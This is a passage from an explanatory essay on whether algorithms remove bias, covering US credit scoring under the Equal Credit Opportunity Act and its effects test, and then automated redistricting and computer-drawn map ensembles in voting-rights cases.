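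Sellers also said that a scorecard had none of a loan officer's prejudices, but its data came from loan officers' past decisions. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so the old loans provided no direct evidence about the people whom earlier managers had turned away. Designers can estimate how those people would have behaved, but only by making assumptions about them.

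### Congress and the effects test

Congress took up credit discrimination largely because women complained about it. Witnesses before the National Commission on Consumer Finance in 1972 described lenders who ignored a wife's income or insisted on her husband's signature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) banned discrimination based on sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976.

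The Act doesn't explicitly say whether a lender can break it unintentionally. The best evidence from the time is the legislative record, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), now responsible for the Act, reviews in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). According to one consumer group, a witness at the hearings before the 1974 Act objected to a draft that defined discrimination as making "any invidious distinction", since this might require proof of intent, and the subcommittee dropped the definition. In 1976 a Senate report said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. It cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact, the theory that a rule that is neutral on its face can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules under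 the Act, relied on this legislative history when it added an "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977.

In 1979 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on "credit card redlining", in which card issuers marked applicants down for where they lived. Fair, Isaac opposed removing predictive facts from scorecards, arguing that less accurate lenders refuse more people who would have paid. The business professor Noel Capon disagreed in *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), criticising the "brute force empiricism" of designers who used any fact that correlated with repayment, whether or not they could explain why.

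A federal court in Georgia considered the same practice in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil*. Amoco had refused a credit card to a white woman who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta, partly because of its ZIP code ratings. The court let her sue but ruled in 1980 that she had not proved the ratings hurt Black applicants. Such proof was hard to get because Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending. This protects applicants from prejudiced loan officers but also leaves outsiders without the records they need to test a scorecard.

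### What Regulation B means by a sound system

Regulation B gives special standing to a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The definition, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), has four conditions:

- The data must compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
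- The system's purpose must be to judge creditworthiness with respect to the lender's "legitimate business interests", such as keeping down bad debts and running costs.
- Its designer must develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if it stops predicting well.

A lender may buy a system, provided it checks the system against its own customers once it has enough of them. Every other way of assessing applicants, including a loan officer's opinion, counts as a "judgmental system". The four conditions are a good test of whether a score predicts what the lender wants to know. None of them requires the lender to check whether the score predicts equally well for every group, or whether another score would work just as well and refuse fewer people from one group.

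A sound system's main privilege is that it can award points for age itself, as long as it does not assign a negative value to applicants aged 62 or over. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess something else that bears on creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will fall at retirement before the loan ends. Suppose a scorecard gives 5 points to people under 25, 12 to those from 25 to 39, and 20 to those from 40 to 61. Applicants aged 62 or over must then get at least 20, and more if the lender's own experience with them warrants it. The lender may mark down a 22-year-old for being 22, which a loan officer using a judgmental system may not do. Congress allowed this in 1976 as a political compromise about which age groups to protect, not as a statistical necessity.

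In its official commentary on the rule, published in the Federal Register (1995), the Federal Reserve wrote that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race. It also warned in the same paragraph that loan officers might still discriminate when they used their discretion alongside a score, and that people could challenge neutral factors in a scorecard under the effects test. The CFPB's current text, *Comment for 1002.2*, keeps the sentence about objectivity and the warning about discretion, but the CFPB deleted the warning about neutral factors in 2026. The sentence about objectivity is accurate if it means only that a scorecard applies the same points to everyone, but without the deleted warning, a lender can more easily quote it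 as though it settled the question of unequal effects.

Lenders, credit bureaus and score developers all benefit from the rule's approval of scoring. Scoring lowers the cost of each lending decision and gives lenders a reason for it that they can defend in court. *Did you know the Equal Credit Opportunity Act addresses the use of credit scores*, published by VantageScore, a company that the three big credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) created, explains that meeting the standard allows lenders to consider a wider range of information. The bureaus sell that information as well as scores. FICO earns a royalty on each of its scores, and it long had a captive market in mortgages because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy most ordinary home loans, relied on those scores. In July 2025, the two companies' regulator announced that lenders could use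 VantageScore 4.0 instead.

### How a score that omits race can differ by race

Rice and Swesnik (2014) argue that credit scores penalise people for using types of credit that borrowers of colour use more often, partly because banks served their neighbourhoods badly. A common example is loans from finance companies, which usually cost more than bank loans. Scoring people on the type of credit they use can produce a racial gap in two different ways, as the example of a hypothetical lender shows.

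Suppose the lender has 1,000 past borrowers in group X, 600 of whom have used a finance company, and 1,000 in group Y, 200 of whom have. The default rate is 16% in group X and 12% in group Y, whether or not borrowers have used a finance company. In the pooled data, 15% of the 800 finance-company customers have defaulted, compared with 13.3% of the other 1,200. The scorecard will therefore deduct points for a finance-company loan, even though such a loan predicts default only as a proxy for group membership.

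Now suppose that in both groups 20% of finance-company customers default and 10% of everyone else does. The overall default rates are still 16% and 12%, but the input now helps predict repayment within each group. A lender that refuses anyone whose risk is above 15% will refuse all finance-company customers, who make up 60% of group X and 20% of group Y. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by rebuilding the scorecard within each group, which removes the input's effect in the pure-proxy case and leaves it unchanged in this one. Disparate-impact law can apply to either case, because the test is whether the lender could meet its needs with a smaller gap between the groups.

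A third cause is missing information. Someone who has borrowed little has a thin credit file, so their score is based on less data. In the next example, people with full files and people with thin files repay equally often, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10%.

| | Full files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would default | 130 | 130 |
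| Approved | 700, with a 4% risk | 300, with a 6% risk |
| Refused | 300, with a 34% risk | 700, with a 16% risk |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 198 | 588 |

Every risk estimate in the table is correct, so the score would pass a validation test in both groups. People with thin files lose out because the score can't identify the good risks among them, but this depends on the lender's limit. At 15%, the lender would still refuse 700 people with thin files and 300 with full files. At 20%, it would lend to everyone with a thin file and still refuse the 300 people with full files.

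Some companies sell lenders "alternative data" to supplement credit files that show little borrowing history. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Hiller and Jones, 2022) mentions social media activity, college grades and the time of day someone applies. Such data may help people who have never borrowed, but it can also introduce new proxies for traits such as race. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. Its model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

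### What studies of lending have found

Congress ordered the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission to study how scores affect access to credit. The Federal Reserve's 2007 report used the credit records of about 300,000 people, matched to government data on race. On a scale where the average person ranked at 50, white people averaged 54, Hispanic people 38 and Black people 26. The researchers rebuilt a score in ways that stopped its inputs from standing in for race, much as in the within-group test above. The results barely changed, and they concluded that the inputs were not proxies for race, though a few were limited proxies for age. Black borrowers also defaulted somewhat more often than their scores predicted. This is good evidence against the view that scores at that time differed by race only because their inputs stood in for race, but it doesn't explain why credit histories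 differed so much.

In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson linked credit files to mortgage data and found that widely used scores predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers. Most of the difference came from thin files, which contain little credit history, and other weaknesses in the data, so letting the model use race or fitting it separately to each group would do little to fix it. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone removed about half of the gap in approval rates. That estimate depends on their model of how lenders behave, but they measured the difference in precision directly.

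*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues, examined racial gaps in mortgage interest rates. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees a mortgage, the lender pays a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers who match on both measures therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, so a racial gap in their interest rates can't be compensation for default. An early version of the paper found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a home, and that the gap was about 40% smaller at lenders that used algorithms.

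The published version puts the total cost to these borrowers at more than $450 million a year. It finds similar gaps at algorithmic and traditional lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps at algorithmic lenders only on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. People who still quote the 40% figure are relying on a result that the published version narrowed. An algorithm can produce such gaps without data on race if it charges more to customers who are less likely to shop around, which is profitable for the lender.

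Other evidence favours automation. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), by Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, used confidential application data, including the recommendations of automated underwriting software. Credit scores, debts and other measures of risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals. The remaining gap was one or two percentage points, and at least part of it reflected risks that the researchers couldn't see directly. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), by Sabrina Howell and colleagues, studied pandemic loans to small businesses. The government carried the credit risk, so banks had little financial reason to avoid any group. Traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their processing, and these firms relied most on automated lenders in places with more racial hostility.

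Automation thus seems to reduce disparities that come from staff treating similar people differently, but it does much less about those that come from credit histories, thin files or a lender's pricing strategy. Both papers can be right, because Bhutta and his co-authors count a lower credit score as a legitimate explanation for a refusal, while Blattner and Nelson ask whether the score was good enough to rely on.

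### Must a lender look for a fairer model?

Under the effects test, a lender could defend a practice with unequal results by showing a legitimate business need. *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, a CFPB examination manual from 2012, adds that the defence fails if a practice with less unequal results could reasonably meet that need equally well. Model multiplicity makes it practical to look for such alternatives, because a designer can train hundreds of variants with different inputs and settings and compare their accuracy and their effects on approvals. If the current model approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.60. A variant that approves 49% and 36% raises the ratio to 0.73. If it predicts default almost as well, it is a candidate for what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

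Much of the argument is about how close a fairer model must come to matching the original's accuracy. The online lender Upstart agreed in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model, after civil rights and borrower groups raised concerns. By the final report in 2024, they had reached an impasse. The firm thought a loss of accuracy within the range of statistical uncertainty shouldn't rule out a fairer model, but Upstart would not accept that standard.

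Lenders and their critics also disagree about who has to search for less discriminatory models. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that lenders should have this duty, because applicants have neither the data nor the model. The CFPB took much the same view in a January 2025 report on its inspections of credit card lenders. Some of the lenders' models had more than 1,000 inputs. CFPB examiners had used free software to find possible alternatives, and they told lenders to look for their own. Opponents reply that choosing a model for its racial results is a decision based on race. Supporters answer that the chosen model still scores every applicant by one formula that doesn't include race. American courts have not settled this question for credit models.

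*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, points out that a model that looks both fairer and equally accurate on past applicants may be neither on new ones, especially if someone picked it from thousands for those results. The paper concludes that no formula can define a less discriminatory model, and that the law needs a standard of reasonable effort. That standard seems workable, since a search on fresh test data costs a large lender little compared with building the model.

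### Where US law stands in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral factor in a scorecard can still break the rule if someone designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group.

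The CFPB bases the change mainly on the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact in laws with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", and the CFPB finds no similar wording in ECOA. It also says that liability could burden developers of AI models and push lenders into considering race. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs* and left the effects test alone for 50 years.

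The argument from the text is serious, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The practical argument is weaker. The National Association of Consumer Advocates says in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the CFPB could not give a concrete example of the harms it wanted to prevent. America's Credit Unions, a lenders' trade group, says in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* that the rule will reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging inclusive credit programmes.

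Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued in Boston on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but they must persuade a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. Judges can do so because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts, not agencies, ultimately decide what a statute means.

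Mortgage borrowers have a stronger claim under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot undo that ruling. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers now have to rely mainly on state law. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

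New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may still break state law, and New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Lenders that operate nationally therefore still have reason to test their scores for such effects. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

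## Can a computer take the politics out of drawing electoral districts?

In the decades when lenders were adopting scorecards, reformers proposed a similar solution to a political problem. They wanted a computer to draw electoral districts without data on party. American voters elect each member of the House of Representatives from a separate district, where the candidate with the most votes wins. States redraw their districts after the census every ten years, a process called redistricting. Independent commissions do this in Britain and Canada, but in most American states the legislature does it, so politicians draw the districts in which they and their colleagues will stand.

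Gerrymandering means drawing district lines to favour a party or group. A mapmaker can pack opponents into a few districts that they win by huge margins, or spread them over many that they narrowly lose. *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2017) traces the word to an 1812 cartoon in a Boston newspaper, which likened a Massachusetts district to a salamander and insinuated that Governor Elbridge Gerry had approved its shape to help his party.

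Legislators could also gain by leaving old lines alone while people moved to the cities. Tennessee had not reapportioned its legislature since 1901, and a county of 2,340 people elected as many representatives as one of 25,316. The Supreme Court let voters sue over this in 1962, and two years later it required districts of roughly equal population. In *Law, computing and redistricting in the 1960s*, the historian Alma Steingart argues that computers became useful for redistricting only after the courts had set a numerical target.

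### Vickrey's procedure and Reagan's computer

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed to end gerrymandering through "an automatic and impersonal procedure". Politicians could argue about the goals and add new ones, but nobody could submit a map. A fixed routine would build districts from census units to meet those goals, with no further human input. Vickrey started with two goals, equal population and compactness (roughly, tidy shapes). He expected the results to be nearly as good as those of "a genuinely disinterested commission".

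Ronald Reagan gave the best-known version of this idea when he was governor of California. In December 1971 he vetoed three redistricting bills passed by a Democratic legislature. One district, which his office nicknamed the "Cory-Dor" after its Democratic incumbent, Kenneth Cory, reached into at least a dozen cities. In January 1972 Reagan told reporters that the only honest method was to "feed into the computer all of the factors except political registration" (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Press Conference Transcripts*, 1972). He said it didn't make much difference who did the work if the rules left politics out.

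One reporter asked why Republicans had not called for this in 1970, when they ran the legislature and expected to draw the maps. Reagan said he had called for it repeatedly in his campaign speeches. Another reporter asked whether party was not the most common interest voters share. "No, not necessarily," Reagan replied, and named farmers, cities, small towns and minority communities instead.

As the second reporter had seen, someone has to decide who deserves a representative before the computer starts, and counting farming but not party as a shared interest is one such decision. Leaving out party registration doesn't remove the influence of party either. Where one party's voters cluster in cities, city boundaries become a proxy for party, and a rule that keeps cities whole will tend to pack those voters together.

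Reagan's position was more careful by June 1973, when a statement for court-appointed experts warned that a computer given only the equal-population rule could distort the whole system of representation. The statement, kept in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Issue Papers*, added that a computer also given "unbiased criteria" could draw equitable districts. By then the California Supreme Court had dealt with the deadlock for the 1972 elections by imposing the congressional map that Reagan had vetoed. In its ruling, also in the *Issue Papers*, the court observed that "innumerable plans" could satisfy the equal-population rule.

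### The strong claim and the modest one

The political scientist Micah Altman, in *Is Automation the Answer?*, a study from the 1990s, collected five arguments for automated redistricting:

- Automation produces a neutral and unbiased map in itself.
- It stops politicians from choosing maps, while still meeting stated social goals.
- It makes them argue about general goals instead of particular maps, where selfish interests are most likely to show.
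- It is a recognisably fair way to carry out whatever goals the political process selects.
- It makes review by courts and the public easier, because the goals and methods are open to view.

Only the claim that automation is inherently neutral is a full neutrality claim. Edward Forrest, who worked for an early software company, made it in 1964. He promised "truly neutral and unbiased" maps, arguing that a computer doesn't know how to gerrymander "because two plus two always equals four". The claim has lasted, and an opinion piece in the California Globe asks why Americans still leave district lines to "mere mortals" in the age of AI.

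Appel objected to claims like Forrest's in 1965, arguing that redistricting standards embody political values and that automating them hides the conflict over those values. Dixon added in 1968 that even rules with no political content can have large political effects. Altman agrees with both. He argues that neutrality depends on the process, the goals and the effects of pursuing those goals in a particular place, and that a computer can supply only the process.

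The other four arguments rest on the more modest claim that a computer can faithfully carry out goals that people have chosen politically. Dixon accepted that automation could help with this. A later objection was that legislators would still vote for or against the computer's map depending on whom it helped. Altman replies that the law could require them to accept it. That would work, but the whole political contest would then be over how the rules are written.

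### Nine precincts and ten maps

Altman's central argument is about that contest. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. Automation is supposed to work the same way. If politicians must agree on rules before they know which map the rules will produce, they have a reason to choose fair ones. A small hypothetical state shows how easily this can fail. It has nine precincts with equal populations, and each votes solidly for party A or party B.

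| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | A | B |
| Row 2 | A | B | A |
| Row 3 | B | B | B |

The state needs three districts. If each row is a district, A wins the top two and B wins the third. If each column is a district, A wins only the left one. Both plans have equal populations, every district is in one piece, and all the districts have the same shape, so no rule about population, contiguity or compactness favors one plan over the other. Yet A wins a majority of seats under the row plan with only four of the nine precincts.

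A program needs some way to break the tie. Suppose one negotiator proposes that it fill districts from left to right, and another that it fill them from top to bottom. Anyone can work out by hand from the last election results that the first proposal would give A an extra seat, though both sound like technical details.

A finer measure of compactness doesn't settle the matter. Eight more maps are possible, each with one straight district and two L-shaped ones. If compactness means a short total perimeter, all ten maps tie, and three of them give A two seats. James Weaver and Sidney Hess, who published one of the first redistricting programs in 1963, instead added up the squared distances from each district's centre to the places in it. Lower is better by that measure, and a straight district scores 2 while an L-shaped one scores 1.33. This rules out both of the original plans and leaves eight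 tied maps, two of which give A two seats.

Vickrey saw that his procedure needed to be unpredictable. Altman points out that it must still reliably deliver the agreed goals, because the public has no reason to accept a process that may not. Everything else that the negotiators care about has to remain unpredictable. Better software makes this harder, because if a program could always find the best map under a given rule, each party could run it in advance on every rule under discussion and support whichever one won it the most seats.

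The problem is worse with parties than with individual politicians. An incumbent who wants a particular street in the district needs to know exactly where a line will fall, while a party only needs to know roughly how many seats a rule will win it. Altman therefore expects automation to curb gerrymanders that protect individuals and encourage those that help parties. Even so, a party that can choose only a general rule has less control than one that can draw every line, and Vickrey's procedure would probably have prevented the Cory-Dor.

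### Why a computer can't simply find the best map

A computer can check all 280 ways to sort nine precincts into three equal groups, only ten of which keep every district in one piece. Real states have far more units. If shape is ignored, there are 126 ways to split 10 counties into two equal groups, about 63 trillion ways to split 50 census tracts, and a 74-digit number of ways to split 250 census blocks. In Altman's example of a state like California, with 100,000 blocks and 50 districts, a computer that had examined a million districts a second since the universe began would still not have finished.

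A huge number of possible maps doesn't make finding the best one hard if some method can rule out most of them without examining each one. Altman gives stronger evidence of difficulty by showing that the problem is NP-hard for several common goals, including equal population, compactness and close contests. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick and exact method for drawing the best districts would therefore also solve many problems in scheduling, packing and logic. Nobody has found such a method, and whether one can exist is the P versus NP question, which remains open. NP-hardness is therefore strong evidence that the problem is difficult, but it doesn't prove that a fast method is impossible.

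Programmers therefore use heuristics, which are shortcuts that often give good answers but don't guarantee the best one. Suppose five towns of 8,000, 7,000, 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000 people must form two districts. A natural shortcut is to take the towns from largest to smallest and add each to whichever district has fewer people. This produces districts of 17,000 and 13,000. Putting the two largest towns together would have given 15,000 in each.

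Most redistricting heuristics start with a map and improve it in small steps, for example by moving a block from one district to its neighbour and keeping the change if the score rises. They stop when no single step helps, even though a very different map might score higher. The final map therefore depends on the starting one. Weaver acknowledged in 1970 that different starting points would usually produce "different sets of districts". The political scientist Stuart Nagel began with the existing districts because he thought incumbents would reject large changes.

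A method can also favour a certain layout. A method from Ohio State University always drew a large central district with the others radiating from it. Arizona's 1980 plan used the same layout for a racial gerrymander, so a judge looking only at the lines could not have told whether the method or a gerrymander had produced them.

NP-hardness is a weaker objection in practice than it sounds, because it concerns exact answers and worst cases, while a court or commission needs only a lawful and sensible map. Software has also improved greatly since Altman wrote. Texas has to fit more than 9,000 precincts into 38 congressional districts, and Wang (2026), in *AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight*, describes tools that draw thousands of rule-following maps for problems of that size. But an institution that settles for a good map cannot claim that the computer found the only right one. Enormous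 numbers of other maps may score almost as well but lead to different people being elected, which is the same problem of model multiplicity that arises with loans.

The score is open to dispute because the designer has to turn each goal into a number. Scholars had proposed nearly two dozen measures of compactness by 1991. Hawaii's constitution lists eight criteria for districts, several of which apply only where practicable, and doesn't say how to weigh them. When researchers asked political scientists to give fixed weights to just two goals, the answers differed widely. Altman predicted that automation would turn arguments about representation into arguments about formulas, which would favour whoever had the most computing power.

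He also argued that computers could not recognise the social patterns that make a place a community. That argument is weaker now, because software can find many such patterns in data. But software still can't settle whether a fishing town belongs with the next port or with the farms inland, because residents may disagree about which connection should count.

### What mapmakers did with computers

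The pioneers of the 1960s had different ideas about who should use their programs. Weaver lived in a Delaware district with 35 times as many people as the state's smallest, and he thought computers "can't introduce politics if no party affiliation is in their memories". He and Hess adapted a method for assigning customers to warehouses and ran it on a computer belonging to the chemical company DuPont. They meant it mainly for courts that had struck down a map and needed a replacement. Nagel wanted to help deadlocked politicians reach a deal, so his program could include past votes and aim for party balance or for one side's advantage.

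In 1965, six years before Reagan's remark, a legislative analyst in California, William Below, adapted Nagel's program to preserve the political status quo, using party registration as an input. When a committee asked about the program's criteria, Below answered in much the same spirit as Reagan's remark, saying that "the mathematical plan is the best plan".

Forrest's program fared worse. His employer kept its details secret, and a New York advisory council that had hired him concluded in 1965 that people could handle some of the problems better than a machine.

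Chandler Harrison Stevens, an independent member of the Massachusetts legislature, connected a program to a television screen so that a user could move a town between districts and see the scores change. He told his colleagues that computers could bring districts within 1% of equal population, and that maps within this limit still varied greatly. The committee took up only the first point. Steingart reports that every plan it later considered met the 1% limit, and that these plans were the least compact.

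Justice John Marshall Harlan similarly warned in a 1969 Supreme Court dissent that a computer could produce countless plans with equal populations, each with "its own very different political ramifications". Steingart concludes that computers increased legislators' power to draw maps in their own interest while staying within the law.

Altman, Mac Donald and McDonald, in *Pushbutton Gerrymanders?*, are less inclined to blame computers. In 1971, three state legislatures had software that could draw districts, but they generally used it to add up data. Only a handful of states used computers for redistricting in 1981, but all except four did in 1991. By 2001, about half had software with an automatic drawing feature, but no commercial package could pursue more than one goal at a time, and the packages handled even a single goal poorly.

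The timing also counts against the idea that computers caused unfair elections. By some measures, the bias in House elections was already growing in the 1980s, before most states had the technology, and the number of close contests rose after the 1991 round. But the number of competitive districts fell in the 1990s, so the three scholars allow that computers may have contributed. Their evidence stops at 2001, so it is of little use for judging today's much more capable software.

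The Brookings Institution's *The Impact of Technology* (2004) records a conference at which the consultant Kimball Brace described a real trial of automatic district drawing. In the late 1970s, Massachusetts expected to lose a seat in Congress. Brace's team ran a program developed with Nagel nearly 100 times, changing the criteria and their weights. Every run eliminated the district of Tip O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, but the district survived. The runs suggest that the result didn't depend on the weights, but they all used one program, so they can't rule out that its method tended to produce that result. When the same software drew what Brace called "beautiful snake districts" in Houston, his team retired it and went back to using computers as adding machines.

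### A lottery among maps

In *Human-centered redistricting automation in the age of AI* (2020), Wendy K. Tam Cho and Bruce Cain argue that people should direct the automation of redistricting. By 2020 supercomputers could explore trillions of maps without human help. Cho and Cain consider leaving the task entirely to computers, since politicians find it so hard to resist using them for gerrymanders. The North Carolina Senate had moved towards this by using a state lottery machine to choose from 1,000 computer-drawn maps. But Cho and Cain think better districts depend on people understanding what the technology can do and managing its misuse.

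A lottery meets part of Vickrey's requirement, because nobody can know which map will be chosen. But the parties can still work out the odds. In the nine-precinct state, a draw among all ten maps gives A an average of 1.3 seats. If the rules allow only straight districts, the average rises to 1.5, and if they allow only the eight maps that score best on Weaver and Hess's measure, it falls to 1.25. Each party would therefore have good reason to fight over which maps the draw includes.

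Cho and Cain returned to the subject in *AI and Redistricting*, where they say the technology can help judges but warn that partisans can also manipulate it. Courts already compare disputed maps with a map ensemble, a large set of computer-drawn maps that follow stated rules.

Mapmakers now use AI mostly for feedback on their drafts. Paul Mitchell, who drew a congressional map for California in 2025 to win more seats for Democrats, told Wang that nobody asks an AI for "the perfect map". It can show a mapmaker that a draft splits 60 cities when computer-drawn maps usually split only 34, or that the draft contains fewer Democratic districts than it could. The same software can help to keep cities whole or to strengthen a gerrymander, depending on which feedback the mapmaker acts on.

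States have been redrawing their maps quickly in 2026, especially since the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in its Callais ruling in April. That month Florida's legislature adopted a map intended to give Republicans four more seats, two days after receiving it from Governor Ron DeSantis. Legislators from both parties had asked about the process, but a senior official would not explain it further, and they voted without knowing exactly who had helped draw the map. Vickrey's procedure would have given them a set of rules to read before they voted, though it would not have made the map neutral.

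## What happens when a court treats computer-drawn maps as the neutral standard?

Vickrey wanted a computer to draw the districts. Researchers and courts have since used computers for a more limited purpose, to provide a standard for judging maps that people draw. Anyone who complains that a map favours a party or weakens a racial group's vote is comparing it with another map, but no state has a natural map for that comparison. Analysts instead use a map ensemble, a large set of computer-drawn maps. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court applied the idea in a new way, measuring minority voters' rights against a mapmaking algorithm whose settings the state chooses.

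### How a map ensemble works

The analyst turns the rules for drawing districts into instructions for a program. Some are requirements, such as keeping each district in one piece, and others are preferences, such as favouring compact shapes. The program then draws thousands or millions of maps. One common method starts with a complete map, merges two neighbouring districts, splits the merged area along a new random line, and repeats this many times. Another builds each map from scratch, one district at a time. The analyst then uses past election results or census data on race to calculate the result each map would produce, and compares the real map's result with the range.

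The computer-drawn maps need to be a representative sample of those the rules allow. *Models, Race, and the Law* (Duchin and Spencer, 2021) criticises older programs that grew districts outwards from starting points. An instruction meant to make districts compact could put the same two counties together in almost every map, though no rule required it. With newer methods, analysts decide in advance how much weight each kind of map should get, then keep sampling until the results stop changing much.

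Suppose a state has ten districts and its real map gives party A seven of them. An analyst draws 10,000 maps under the state's written rules, then another 10,000 under the same rules plus a requirement to keep cities whole.

| Seats for party A | Maps under the written rules | Maps that also keep cities whole |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500 | 200 |
| 5 | 5,200 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 3,270 | 5,400 |
| 7 | 30 | 2,100 |

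Only 0.3% of the maps drawn under the written rules give A seven seats, which is good evidence that the mapmakers were also pursuing some other aim. It doesn't prove that they were helping party A, because they may have been keeping cities whole, and 21% of the maps that keep cities whole give A seven seats. An ensemble can show that a map is unusual under a set of rules, but not that the rules are fair.

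The middle of the range isn't necessarily the fairest either. Duchin and Spencer compare maps to coins tossed 1,000 times. A coin that lands heads 586 times is probably biased, but one that lands heads 504 times is no fairer than one that lands heads 508 times. A fair coin lands heads exactly 500 times in only about 2.5% of such trials.

### Race-blind maps as a baseline

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act bans voting rules that result in members of a racial group having "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect the candidates they want. For decades, courts judged this partly by comparing the group's share of seats with its share of the population, although the Act gives nobody a right to proportional representation. In 2008 the federal judge Frank Easterbrook suggested another comparison, in which a computer could draw a thousand maps of compact districts without using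 race and a court could see how many of those districts minority voters would control.

In *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights* (2021), Chen and Stephanopoulos examined what this standard would mean in practice. For each of 19 states, they generated 1,000 race-blind maps of lower house districts that did at least as well as the real map on population equality, compactness and respect for local boundaries. They then estimated how each racial group voted and counted the opportunity districts, which they define as districts where the party minority voters prefer has a majority and minority voters outnumber other voters within that party.

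Most of the real maps had more opportunity districts than the race-blind maps. Alabama had 27 for Black voters, four more than its median race-blind map. Florida, by contrast, had seven for Hispanic voters, three fewer than its median race-blind map. Chen and Stephanopoulos also drew maps that ignored party but kept the existing number of opportunity districts. Comparing the two sets suggested that race-blind maps would help Republicans in the Deep South and change the balance between the parties little elsewhere. They stressed that they were describing the race-blind baseline, not recommending it.

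Duchin and Spencer doubt that these counts are reliable. The voting estimates came from a single contest, the 2012 presidential election, and from a statistical method that infers how groups vote from precinct results. When they changed four settings in the estimation but kept the same definition of an opportunity district, the count for the real Texas map ranged from 34 to 51 of the 150 seats. Chen and Stephanopoulos had reported 46. The original study also applied the same strict rule about keeping counties whole in every state it covered, although Delaware and Illinois have no such rule.

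Duchin and Spencer also object to the baseline itself. A group that makes up a quarter of a state's population and is spread evenly across it will be a minority in every district. They drew two million race-blind maps for each of 57 sets of districts in 20 states, and none of the 114 million maps had majority-Black districts in proportion to the state's Black population. For Louisiana's six seats in Congress, only six of the two million maps had even one majority-Black district. Laying random lines over existing neighbourhoods also builds in the effects of past housing discrimination. The method is not fully blind to race either, because a court would need detailed racial data to check whether a map met the standard.

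The Texas result undermines precise counts for individual states, but both pairs of scholars still expect race-blind maps to reduce minority representation overall. Whether that would remove an unfair advantage or restore an old disadvantage depends on what these voters are legally entitled to, which no one can determine by drawing more maps.

### The state's own rules as the baseline

The dispute reached the Supreme Court through Louisiana, where about a third of the population is Black. The legislature's 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six. A federal court found that the map probably violated section 2, so the legislature drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Legislators chose that route to protect three Republican members of Congress, including Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Another group of voters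 then sued, arguing that the state had unlawfully sorted people by race.

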